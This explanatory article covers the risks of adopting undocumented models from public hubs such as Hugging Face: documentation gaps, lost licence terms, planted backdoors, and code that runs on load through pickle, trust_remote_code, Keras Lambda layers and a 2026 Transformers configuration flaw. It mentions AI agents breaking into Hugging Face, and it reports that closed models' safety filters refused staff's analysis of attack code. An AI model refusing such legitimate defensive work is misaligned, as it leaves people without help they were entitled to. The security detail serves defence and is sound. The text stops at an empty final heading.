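# Risks of using undocumented third-party AI models from public model hubs

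## Model hubs, and what an organisation downloads from them

A public model hub is a website where anyone can publish AI models for others to download. Publishers range from the largest technology companies to individual students. An organisation that downloads a model and builds it into its own system (an "adopter") usually pays nothing and has no contract with the publisher. Publishers often leave out who trained a model, on what data, how well it did in tests and where it fails. A model counts as undocumented when so much is missing that an adopter cannot judge its risks. An undocumented model may work very well, but it may also run hostile code on the adopter's computers, expose the adopter's data, or fail in ways that nobody tested for.

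The main hub is Hugging Face, whose public catalogue, *Models*, had 3,192,960 entries on 28 October 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients in September, when the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion. The purchase had not yet closed according to Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA*, a French report from December. Users added about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, based on figures in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report. That number appears to include datasets and small applications as well as models.

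Anyone with an account can upload a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares five hubs and shows that they handle files differently. Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware. Kaggle Models does not publicly document any such scan and relies mainly on the isolation of its own cloud computers. PyTorch Hub stores no models and instead fetches them from GitHub, the code-sharing site, using a short script that the publisher supplies. A malware scan does not show whether a model does what its publisher claims.

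Most models in the catalogue are hardly used. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of a Hugging Face study from August, reports that 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. The popular models are mostly small, and many are old. Models with under a billion weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model computes) account for 83% of all downloads, and thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022. An adopter can cite other people's use as weak evidence that a model works for about 45,000 models, but there is almost no such evidence for the other three million or so.

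Organisations still have good reasons to download models. Training one from scratch takes data, specialised hardware and people who know how to use both, and a mid-size company often lacks at least one of these. A downloaded model can be running the same day on the adopter's own machines, so customer records need not go to an outside provider. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the growth of open models to lower costs, a narrowing performance gap and a wish for more control. 凤凰网 reports Hugging Face's estimate that leading open models match closed ones on some benchmarks two to five months later, at about a tenth of the cost in some uses. Hugging Face has a business interest in that comparison, and the comparison concerns the newest and largest models, so it is poor evidence about the small classifiers many adopters want.

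Control over a model can matter more to an organisation than its price. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with closed models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. According to The AI Wire, they finished the analysis with an open model on their own infrastructure.

### What a repository contains

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder with a version history like those programmers use for code. The adopter's software downloads the folder, or the parts it needs, and a loading library turns the files into a working model.

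| Part | What it holds | What happens when the model loads or runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, from a few megabytes to hundreds of gigabytes | The library copies them into memory, and the model combines them with each input to compute an answer |
| Configuration | The type of network, its dimensions and often the names of its output classes | The library reads it first and builds an empty network of that shape for the weights to fill |
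| Tokenizer or preprocessing files | Rules for turning raw input into numbers: a vocabulary for text, sizes for images, scaling factors for columns of figures | The application passes every input through them before the model computes anything |
| Chat template | A small template, with some programming logic of its own, that arranges instructions and messages into one text | Chat software fills it in at each request; a fraud classifier would normally have none |
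| Python code (optional) | Definitions of network designs that the standard library lacks | If the adopter allows it, the code runs on the adopter's machine with the permissions of the program that loads the model |
| Model card | A description for human readers of the model's purpose, training data, tests and limits | Nothing: the model runs the same without it |

Mistakes in the supporting files can do as much damage as bad weights. For example, the configuration of a model that sorts payments might link output 0 to "legitimate" and output 1 to "fraud". If the publisher swapped the two names, the model's calculations would be unchanged, but legitimate payments would be labelled as fraud and fraudulent ones as legitimate. Similarly, if the model was trained on amounts in pounds but the adopter's system supplies pence, every amount would be a hundred times too large. Both mistakes can occur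 without producing an error message.

A file's name does not always show which parts of a model it contains. Digregorio and colleagues distinguish self-contained formats, which hold everything the library needs to rebuild the model, from formats that hold only weights or only a configuration and need a separate definition of the network. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on ordinary computers, can pack weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file, so an organisation that believes it has downloaded only the weights may also have downloaded the other parts.

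A publisher can replace any file in a repository after the adopter has finished testing, and a system that always fetches the newest version will download the replacement without anyone approving it.

### Base models and derivatives

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The starting model is called the base model. A derivative is any model made from it, whether by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. A derivative can itself serve as a base, so a model can be several steps removed from the original, with a different publisher at each step.

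Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common base on Hugging Face. It had 151,448 derivatives in the August count that Constellation Research quotes, and more than 170,000 in the autumn report. Alibaba made few of them. According to The AI Wire, Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, describes a layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage the major base models.

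For this reason, an adopter can easily misread a model's title. The familiar name in it often belongs to the maker of the base model, while someone else made the file. Such files can be popular. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's catalogue showed 1.73 million downloads for one community account's reworked version of Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's original.

Anyone along the chain can also deliberately add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The model can perform normally on other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor.

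### The fraud-detection vendor

The *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (Sotiropoulos, January 2025), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a hypothetical mid-size software company that sells fraud detection. The company takes an openly available classification model, trains it on additional datasets and hosts the result for its customers. The system looks for patterns of fraud only in transaction data and avoids inferences about people's personal characteristics.

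The company then finds a model on a public hub that beats every rival on false positives. The model has no model card or other documentation, and its developer cannot provide more details. Fewer false positives would set the company's product apart in the market, so it decides to switch, and it records its comparison with the other models. (The guide accompanies the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code under which an operator has to justify such a choice in writing.)

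In fraud detection, a false positive is an honest payment that the system flags as fraud. Suppose a vendor's customers handle a million payments a day, of which a thousand are fraudulent. A model that wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments would hold up 9,990 a day, while one that flags 0.5% would hold up 4,995. That reduction is worth a lot to a retailer. But the vendor also needs to know how much fraud the new model misses, because a model that never flagged anything would have no false positives. The guide's example doesn't include that figure.

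Sotiropoulos writes that poorly documented or untrusted components make "data leaks or unexpected behaviour" more likely. Both risks apply here, because further training would expose the model to customers' transaction records, and the vendor does not know what the model learned in earlier training.

The guide does not explain why the developer has no more to offer. Its suggestions for reducing the risk include contracting former members of the development team to help with testing, so it seems more likely that the team has broken up than that it has something to hide, though an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

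### Undocumented, untrusted, malicious

"Undocumented", "untrusted" and "malicious" mean different things, and none implies the others, though people often use them as if they did. A model is undocumented if the record of it is missing or incomplete. It is untrusted if the adopter has no past dealings, verified identity or contract that gives it good reason to rely on the publisher. It is malicious if someone built or altered it to do harm.

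A model can have any one of these properties alone. For example, the fraud vendor's own data team might have trained a model three years ago and kept no notes. That model would be undocumented, and no one could now say which payments it learned from or where it fails, but the vendor trusts its staff and nobody meant any harm.

A graduate student might publish a model with a careful, accurate model card that lists its data sources, test results and weaknesses. If the vendor has never heard of the student and has not checked any of the card, the model is untrusted, even though it is well documented and harmless.

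A malicious model that looks respectable is hard to screen out. For example, an intruder could take over a well-known company's account and replace the model's weights, leaving its excellent model card unchanged. The vendor would trust the publisher and find nothing wrong with the documentation. A rule that allowed only documented models from known publishers would not block this model.

The model in the guide is undocumented. It is also untrusted, at least until the vendor establishes who the developer is and why it should rely on them. Nothing in the example suggests malice. The guide puts "poorly documented" and "untrusted" components under one heading, which is sensible for deciding whether to write down a justification, but the remedies differ. The vendor can make up for some missing documentation by running its own tests, but it would still need to identify the developer separately,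 and doing so would not replace the tests.

### Where harm can enter

The model file is the most direct route for an attack. Some formats can carry instructions that the computer executes while it reads the file, and optional Python code or a chat template can open similar routes. Malicious instructions can do the same harm as any hostile program, such as stealing passwords or giving an attacker access to the company's network. Clubic reports, from an interview with Hugging Face's head of product, that attackers sometimes use public repositories on the site as a starting point for attacks. Hubs and loading libraries offer some protection, but Digregorio and colleagues concluded that most of them address the risk only in part and often leave the rest to the user.

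An attacker can also mislead adopters about who published a model. They can open an account under a name close to a known company's, or steal the company's credentials and publish under its real name. Hugging Face now sells a monitoring service, Nightwatch, that looks for suspicious account activity. In one example Hugging Face published, someone at two suspicious addresses used an access token to open 60 private repositories and copy 22. A token that also allowed changes would let an intruder replace a model's files.

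The weights themselves can also be harmful, even if the model passes a malware scan and comes from a genuine publisher. They pick up errors from the training data, and they may contain a backdoor that someone planted. Weights can also retain pieces of the data they were trained on, so the model may contain other people's records when the fraud vendor downloads it, and the vendor's own records after further training. An engineer cannot find any of these problems by reading the weights and has to test how the model behaves, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

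Even a model with clean files, an honest publisher and sound weights can do harm if the adopter uses it on something other than what its makers tested. The fraud model's makers may have measured its low false-positive rate on one country's card payments several years ago, while the vendor uses it on instant bank transfers. Without a model card, the vendor cannot tell how much its use differs from the original one. The difference can also grow without any change to the model. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a change in money-laundering law that makes smaller, previously normal payments suspicious, and the model would continue to pass them.

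## What model documentation leaves out

A model card is supposed to record how the publisher made and tested a model. Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine sections of their template as basic facts about the model, intended use, factors, performance measures, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and warnings and advice. Factors are the groups and conditions across which results might vary, such as countries and types of payment for a fraud model.

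Under the template, publishers who cannot describe their training data in full should at least give the distribution of those factors within it. A bank that cannot release its payment records, for example, could still state what share of them came from each country.

Hugging Face displays a text file in each repository as the model card. The file can begin with machine-readable tags for details such as the licence, training datasets and base model, followed by ordinary prose. Publishers can leave any of it blank.

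### What each gap leaves undecided

If the publisher does not name the training data, the fraud vendor cannot tell whether the model learned from payments like its customers'. It also cannot rule out that the model has already seen the records the vendor plans to test it on, which would make the test too easy. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the tags of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and found a training dataset named for 7.1% of them. Some publishers list their sources in detail but keep the data private, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts their models in a separate category. From such a list, the vendor could judge whether the data was relevant but could not check it for errors.

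A derivative inherits much of its base model's behaviour, so an adopter who knows the base can look up its tests and any known flaws. Jewitt and colleagues found a base-model tag on 29.6% of models. The rest include models with no base and derivatives older than the tag, which Hugging Face introduced in November 2023 (González, Franch and colleagues, 2026, *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*). The tag also doesn't show whether a model was trained on text that another model wrote. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, observe that publishers rarely disclose this in any standard way.

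A statement of intended use would let the vendor see whether that use covers instant bank transfers or whether they need fresh testing. Such statements are rare for small classifiers. For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four people read the cards of the 500 most downloaded sentiment classifiers on Hugging Face, which sort text into positive, neutral and negative. They found no information on direct use for 85% of the models, and none on unsuitable uses for 99%.

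Readers need the test conditions to interpret evaluation results. A fraud classifier typically gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags payments above some threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would flag fewer honest payments and miss more fraud, so a publisher could lower the false-positive rate without improving the model. Model cards have a place for the threshold, but Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found no threshold information in 45 of 48 long cards for popular models. Many of those models generate text or images and have no such threshold. Documentation can also omit what a model's output means. Kadasi and colleagues found that 23% of the sentiment models returned labels that did not show which sentiment they represented.

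In the limitations section, a publisher can describe the model's known failures. The cards of 96% of the sentiment models had nothing on bias, risks or limitations. Chae and colleagues found that when the makers of larger models do write about risk, they often give general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", without test results to support them. A warning that the model "may misclassify some payments" would not help the fraud vendor. If the publisher wrote that the model misses runs of small payments to the same account, the vendor could add a rule to catch them.

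If the licence is missing, the vendor cannot tell whether it may sell a product containing the model. Without a version history, it also cannot tell whether the published results are for the file it downloaded. The repository's log records when someone replaced the weights, but not how the change affected accuracy. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found that publishers track versions haphazardly or not at all, and that they rarely revise the documentation after a major update.

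The vendor could ask the publisher about any of these gaps if it had a contact. Toma and colleagues examined 48 model cards, and 27 listed no contact, even though the researchers had selected all 48 for length and popularity.

### Why the counts differ

Documentation on Hugging Face appears almost complete in some studies and very sparse in others, because the studies looked at different models and counted different things. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), one of the largest, examined AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components, data, licences and origins. The researchers generated one for each model with a free tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation.

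| Study | Models | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | All 1,922,385 on Hugging Face, August 2025 | Tags | Training dataset 7.1%, base model 29.6% |
| González and colleagues | All 1,533,973 on Hugging Face, March 2025 | Cards with any text | 68.5% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, 2026 | Fields in a generated bill of materials | Licence 73.1%, datasets 39.4%, limitations 16.7% |
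| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Presence of a card, a licence and safety fields | Card 99.6%, explicit licence 85.0%, safety-specific fields 75.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 of varied types and sizes, 2025 | Topics covered, and in what depth | Evaluation metrics over 90%, safety evaluation about 65% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 most downloaded sentiment classifiers, August 2024 | Entries that human readers could find | Nothing on training data 68%, nothing on evaluation 74% |

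Popular models nearly always have a model card, but obscure models, which make up most of the hub, often have none. For a little-known fraud classifier, González and colleagues' figure of 68.5% is therefore a better guide than Chae and colleagues' figure of 99.6%.

The two studies of 500 models seem to conflict on whether more popular models are better documented. Kadasi and colleagues found a fairly strong link, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between downloads and the share of complete entries (1 would be perfect agreement). Chae and colleagues found practically no link between downloads and the number of governance terms in a card. The difference is probably due to the samples. Chae and colleagues compared very popular models with one another, whereas in Kadasi and colleagues' sentiment study, nearly all the downloads went to the first 100 models and the other 400 were barely used.

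A card can also be almost empty. In Erfan and colleagues' sample, 99.99% of the bills of materials had a description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, went beyond placeholder text. Some publishers copy a card from another model. Among the models that González and colleagues matched to software-engineering tasks, only 52% had documentation of their own, and one card had 715 near-duplicates. Copying is a particular problem with derivatives, because the test results on a copied card may belong to the base model.

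The figures for safety information also overstate how much is documented. Chae and colleagues measured coverage by searching for keywords, so a passing mention could count as much as a full test report. Mamirov and colleagues distinguished detailed information from a mention, and found that many of the cards that covered safety evaluation did so superficially.

Researchers who count tags miss whatever publishers wrote in prose. González and colleagues looked for evaluation results in a structured part of the card and found them for 279 of 5,027 software-engineering models, or 5.55%, far below the 90% in the 100-card study. Much of the gap is probably due to where the researchers looked, though the models also differed. Prose is hard to search automatically because publishers use so many different headings. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 section names.

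Some facts appear in a model's technical paper but not on its card. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of 26 code-generation models, examined 14 aspects covered by the standards for model and dataset cards and found the fullest disclosure in papers on ten. None of the 26 cards used Hugging Face's carbon emissions tag, although some of the papers discussed emissions. An adopter who finds a sparse card should therefore look for a paper before deciding that the model is undocumented, and check that the paper describes the same model.

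Researchers also use different rules to decide whether a derivative's training data is disclosed. The annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* considered only the data that the derivative's own publisher had added. They would mark a fine-tuned version of BERT, a Google language model with public training data, as "not disclosed" if its publisher did not name the new data. When Jewitt and colleagues traced chains of models and datasets, they accepted a dataset listed for any of a model's ancestors. Their 7.1% figure, however, is based only on the tags on the model itself.

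The lowest figures from Erfan and colleagues need the most caution. None of their bills of materials for the 97,940 models contained a statement of intended use. Human readers found some information about direct use for roughly 15% of the sentiment classifiers, so a true rate of zero is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear.

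### Stated and measured performance

Kadasi and colleagues also ran the 500 sentiment models to check whether models with more complete cards perform better. They tested each on tweets, product reviews and sentences about finance, first as downloaded and then after fine-tuning. They measured performance with the F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses examples of a class or wrongly assigns examples to it. They then compared each model's scores before fine-tuning with the share of 39 card entries its publisher had completed.

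Models with more detailed cards did slightly better. The researchers divided the test examples into seven groups by source and difficulty. The rank correlation between card detail and performance was 0.15 to 0.23 in six groups and close to zero in the seventh. Some models with detailed cards did badly, and some with sparse cards beat them. The researchers concluded that documentation alone "is not a reliable indicator of model performance".

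The researchers also compared their measurements with the publishers' stated scores. About 60% of the models had no stated score. Of those they could compare, about 88% scored lower in the researchers' tests than on their model cards. The paper describes this as publishers overstating performance, but the test cannot show that. Almost none of the publishers had specified their evaluation data, so the researchers had to use other datasets from similar fields. A model often does worse on unfamiliar data, even if its publisher reported an honest result. Some models were also tested on tasks they were not made for. One of the paper's examples of a popular but weak model is a German classifier that ranked 12th in downloads and 266th on the easier tweets, which are in English.

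The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new comments from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries. The models' average score on these comments was 0.41, compared with an average stated score of 0.74. Part of that drop may come from how the comments were labelled. The four students who labelled them agreed with one another only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), so some answers that counted as errors may have been reasonable. Even so, an adopter that planned around a score of 0.74 could have gotten much worse results than it expected.

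The study covers only sentiment analysis, so its percentages may not apply to fraud models. But the same problem arises whenever a publisher's test data differs from the adopter's, so the fraud vendor should treat any stated false-positive rate as a result for another company's payments. A blank model card doesn't prove that a model is poor, and the vendor may be right that the undocumented model performs better than competing models. A performance test still wouldn't show whether the vendor has the right to use it.

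### How licence terms get lost

Most open models and datasets have permissive licences such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause. These let anyone use, change and pass on a work, as long as copies keep the licence text and the copyright notice. To check whether publishers meet these conditions, Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it to an application on GitHub. In 28,724 of the chains, all three parts had a permissive label.

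Few of the datasets and models in those chains had the documents to support the label. The full licence text and a copyright notice were both included in 2.3% of 1,015 datasets and 3.2% of 4,077 models, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 applications. The rate was no higher among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, of which seven had both.

The researchers suggest that the design of the two sites explains the difference. Programmers on GitHub usually put the full terms in a separate licence file, while publishers on Hugging Face usually enter only the licence's name in the model card. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a very popular model for comparing sentences, has an Apache-2.0 label but no licence text. The researchers found 907 applications built on it, whose developers cannot pass on the licence text because they did not receive it with the model.

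Copyright notices also disappear when the original publisher has supplied complete documents. Jewitt and colleagues took the few datasets and models with such documents and searched for the same notices further down the chain. The notice was still present in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model, and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application. They searched by software for the exact wording, so they would have missed rephrased notices.

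An adopter who passes on a model without the required notices may fall outside the terms of the licence, and ordinary copyright would then apply. Courts have enforced such conditions for conventional software. In 2024, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaching the GPL, a stricter kind of open-source licence. Enforcement is less certain for AI models. Chae and colleagues point out that model weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, and no court has settled the question.

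A lost restriction could harm an adopter more than a lost notice. Suppose a researcher releases a set of payment records for non-commercial use only. Someone else trains a fraud model on them, labels it MIT-licensed and does not mention the dataset. A vendor that adopts the model would see a licence that permits commercial use and have no reason to ask a lawyer whether the dataset's terms also bind it.

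A model's card can also omit terms that apply to its use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the models' cards or licences. DeepSeek applies the MIT licence to its distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The licences of the original base models also apply, so an adopter who read only the MIT label would miss some of the terms.

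### Cards and bills of materials written by software

Writing documentation takes time, and language models can now do part of the work. Toma and colleagues gave a language model the files from a repository and any associated paper, and asked it to write a model card. They tried this on 48 models that already had long human-written cards for comparison. A panel of other language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards fully correct and typically reported one faulty section in each of the others. The researchers did not independently verify the reported errors.

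About 23% of the errors were guesses. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the generator used the model's name to guess which language it specialised in. Such a guess may well be right, but a reader could easily mistake it for information the publisher had confirmed.

Results would probably be worse for an undocumented model because it often has no paper. When the researchers removed one kind of source at a time, losing the paper had the greatest effect, while losing configuration and tokenizer files made little difference. Even in this well-documented group, the generated cards did not name the training datasets for 17 models, compared with three of the human-written cards.

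A program can read the size of a network from its configuration, but it can't find out which bank supplied a fraud model's payment data, or which years the data covers, if the developer never recorded them.

Automatically generated bills of materials have the same weakness, which a respectable score can hide. The bills that Erfan and colleagues generated averaged 54.3 out of 100, and none scored below 46.6. Every bill received 20 points for including required items such as the format's name and a serial number, but model-card information was only 19.5% complete on average. An adopter whose procurement rules require only "an AI bill of materials" could receive a valid file that omits most of the information the adopter needs.

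The bills of materials were more useful when the publisher had kept better records. Of the bills for models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, 49% included technical limitations, compared with 7% for models with neither. Erfan and colleagues also describe AIBoMGen, a tool that creates a signed bill of materials during training and records the datasets and computing environment. The publisher has to run it during training, so it cannot help an adopter with a model that is already on a hub.

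## Code that runs when a model file is loaded

A model with a complete card and a signed bill of materials can still run hostile code on the adopter's computer. This can happen as soon as software loads the model, before anyone has tested its accuracy.

Many ordinary models come in formats that can run code when loaded, but researchers have found attacks in only a tiny share of these models. Anyone adopting a model therefore needs to know both whether its file can run code and whether the code in it is hostile.

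### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's general-purpose serialization format, used to save an object from a program's memory to a file and rebuild it later. PyTorch, one of the most popular machine-learning libraries, uses pickle in its ordinary model files. Developers who use scikit-learn, a library for simpler models such as many fraud classifiers, often save their models with pickle or a closely related format such as joblib.

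A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where each instruction can add items to the top or take them off. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the instructions that matter for security into three groups: those that import something from a Python library, those that call a function and those that change an existing object.

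Harmless models need these instructions too. To rebuild an array of weights, for example, a file can name a library function that makes arrays, supply the numbers and dimensions, and tell Python to call the function. But ordinary pickle loading doesn't restrict which function a file may name. The file in this example names `print`, which displays text on the screen:

| Step | Instruction in the file | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
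|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import `print` | Finds the function and puts it on the stack | `print` |
| 2 | Add the word "hello" | Puts the word on top | `print`, "hello" |
| 3 | Pack the word as an argument | Wraps it in the form that a function call needs | `print`, ("hello") |
| 4 | Call the function | Takes both items off, runs `print` on the word and puts the result back | An empty value, because `print` returns nothing |
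| 5 | Stop | Hands the top item to the program that opened the file | Nothing |

The word appears on the screen at step 4, before the program receives anything from the file. The program then gets an empty value instead of a model and will probably report an error, but the function has already run. An attacker would choose a function that runs system commands, and could have the file then rebuild a working model so that the engineer would notice nothing.

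A file's name does not reliably show whether it contains pickle. PyTorch files ending in .pt, .pth or .bin are usually ZIP archives with a pickle file inside. Qin and colleagues checked 1,265 files that had suspicious extensions but no valid scan result from Hugging Face, and found that 685 of them needed pickle to load.

### Python files and trust_remote_code

The optional Python files in a repository run only with the adopter's permission. In Transformers, Hugging Face's main loading library, the adopter grants permission by setting `trust_remote_code` to `True`. PyTorch Hub has a similar option, `trust_repo`.

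According to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, the library then downloads the repository's Python files and looks for certain file names, such as those beginning with "modeling_". It automatically imports the matching files, which runs their code. Their example of a model that loads this way is DeepSeek-R1, a well-known language model, so an adopter can have a good reason to turn the option on.

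The researchers also read more than 600 online discussions about these options. Many developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read descriptive information about a model. Others confused it with fixing the model's version, which stops a publisher from swapping in new code later but still lets the code in the chosen version run.

Datasets can also carry code. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2024 Hugging Face's dataset library ran a dataset's loading script by default. The company planned to require `trust_remote_code=True` for these scripts in the library's next major release. The fraud vendor could have faced this risk when downloading extra training data, even if the model was harmless.

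### Executable layers in Keras and TensorFlow

Keras, another machine-learning library, lets developers write a network layer, called a Lambda layer, in their own Python code. A fraud model might use one to convert pence to pounds. The saved model file can include the layer's compiled code, which a publisher could replace with malicious code.

Keras has a "safe mode" that refuses to load Lambda layers from untrusted files. It is on by default but applies only to the newer .keras format. Older models often use the .h5 format, which can also contain Lambda layers. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in loaders that advertise security features, including the first officially recognised vulnerabilities in Keras's safe mode. Each let a model file run any code its author chose.

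TensorFlow, the framework many Keras models run on, has a format called SavedModel that stores a model as a graph of operations, some of which can read or write files. Zhao and colleagues flagged 35 uses of risky operations but did not investigate them further because the operations could not directly issue system commands. Digregorio and colleagues, however, list SavedModel as able to run arbitrary code by design. They also cite research in which TensorFlow operations accessed files and the network while a model was making predictions, so an adopter who monitored only the loading step could miss the harm.

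### The Transformers flaw of June 2026

In June 2026, Pluto Security described a flaw in Transformers that let a model run code even when `trust_remote_code` was `False`. The company's write-up, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, traces the flaw to several design decisions that were fairly harmless by themselves.

When Transformers loaded a model, it copied every entry in the configuration file into its own settings, including some that only the library was meant to control. One of these settings selected the code for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The library removed the public version of this setting from incoming files but not the internal one. A separate feature could download faster attention code from any Hugging Face repository, given its name.

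A publisher could therefore name their own code repository in the configuration file, and the adopter's computer would download and run that code during an ordinary load, without a warning. This worked with any weight format, so an adopter who had banned pickle files and left `trust_remote_code` off was still exposed.

Accounts disagree about which versions of the transformers library were vulnerable. MITRE's official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to the last 5.2 release, and only on computers that also had the optional `kernels` package. The narrower range, which SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports, is probably more accurate because Pluto Security identified the release that introduced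 the vulnerable code. In either case, the remedy is to upgrade to 5.3.0 or later, according to GitHub advisory GHSA-29pf-2h5f-8g72, republished by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

Pluto Security estimates that people and automated systems downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the six months before the fix. That figure greatly overstates the number of exposed computers. One company's build system can download the same library many times a day, and most downloads did not include `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. An attack also required someone to load a malicious model.

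None of these accounts describes a real attack that used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 26 May, but that was nine days before Pluto Security published demonstration code. Many users were slow to upgrade. Nearly three months after Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security partly blames the release notes, which gave the fix little prominence.

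The flaw also gets around a common company rule against `trust_remote_code=True`. A security team could search its programs for that setting, find nothing and wrongly conclude that no downloaded model could run code. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) recommends opening outside models in an isolated environment first, which would limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

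### What researchers have found on hubs

Model files that can run code when loaded are common. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 22,834 model files in 4,023 Hugging Face repositories and found that 13,466 of them (59%) used non-safetensors formats that it classed as unsafe. This count measures exposure and does not show that those files were hostile. The studies below also examined what the code did, using different methods.

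| Study | What the researchers examined | What could run code | Attacks or demonstrations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 model repositories on Hugging Face, 2024 | Pickle accounted for about 55% of the model formats found | 91 models |
| Zhao and colleagues | 176,386 datasets on Hugging Face, 2024 | 6,578 had loading scripts | 9 scripts |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, published January 2026 | 36,697 had custom Python code | None confirmed |
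| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 popular repositories on Hugging Face, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 929 contained pickle files | None in the 706 files inspected by hand |

Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models, about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Some of the 91 were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. Nobody had a full list of the malicious models on the hub, so Zhao and colleagues could not measure how many MalHug had missed.

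Ten models from one account could have done serious damage because they opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets an attacker run commands on it. The account labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but they did connect to outside servers. One of the nine malicious dataset scripts stole passwords and cookies from Chrome and sent them to a remote server.

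The researchers found more malicious items from the first half of 2024 than from earlier periods. This may reflect a rise in attacks, but the hub was also growing quickly, and the count does not show whether the share of malicious uploads increased.

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face, 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, and in all 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub. In total, about 46,000 repositories contained code that could run on an adopter's computer. Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face had documented automatic malware scanning; OpenMMLab relied on people to review submissions.

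The researchers then ran several code-checking tools on the Python files that could run during loading. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned `assert`, a Python command that stops a program when a condition is false. Careless use of `assert` can make software fragile, but it isn't an attack. Another tool, YARA, searches for patterns, including some associated with malware. It found matches in 7% of these repositories, but 83% of the matches were to the signature of a harmless 3D graphics format. Treating the 7% as a malware rate would therefore badly overstate the danger.

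In 2025, heise online, a German technology news site, reported that the security company ReversingLabs had found two malicious models on Hugging Face containing reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged them as unsafe. ReversingLabs thought the model it examined looked like a test of the technique. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files, so anyone who tried to load them the usual way would probably have gotten an error.

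A more popular malicious repository appeared in May 2026 and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before its removal. According to Pluto Security, the security company HiddenLayer found that it stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys people use to log in to other computers. Victims had to run a script from the repository themselves, so the download count doesn't measure infections. No model-loading setting would have protected someone who ran the script.

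### What safetensors and weights-only loading prevent

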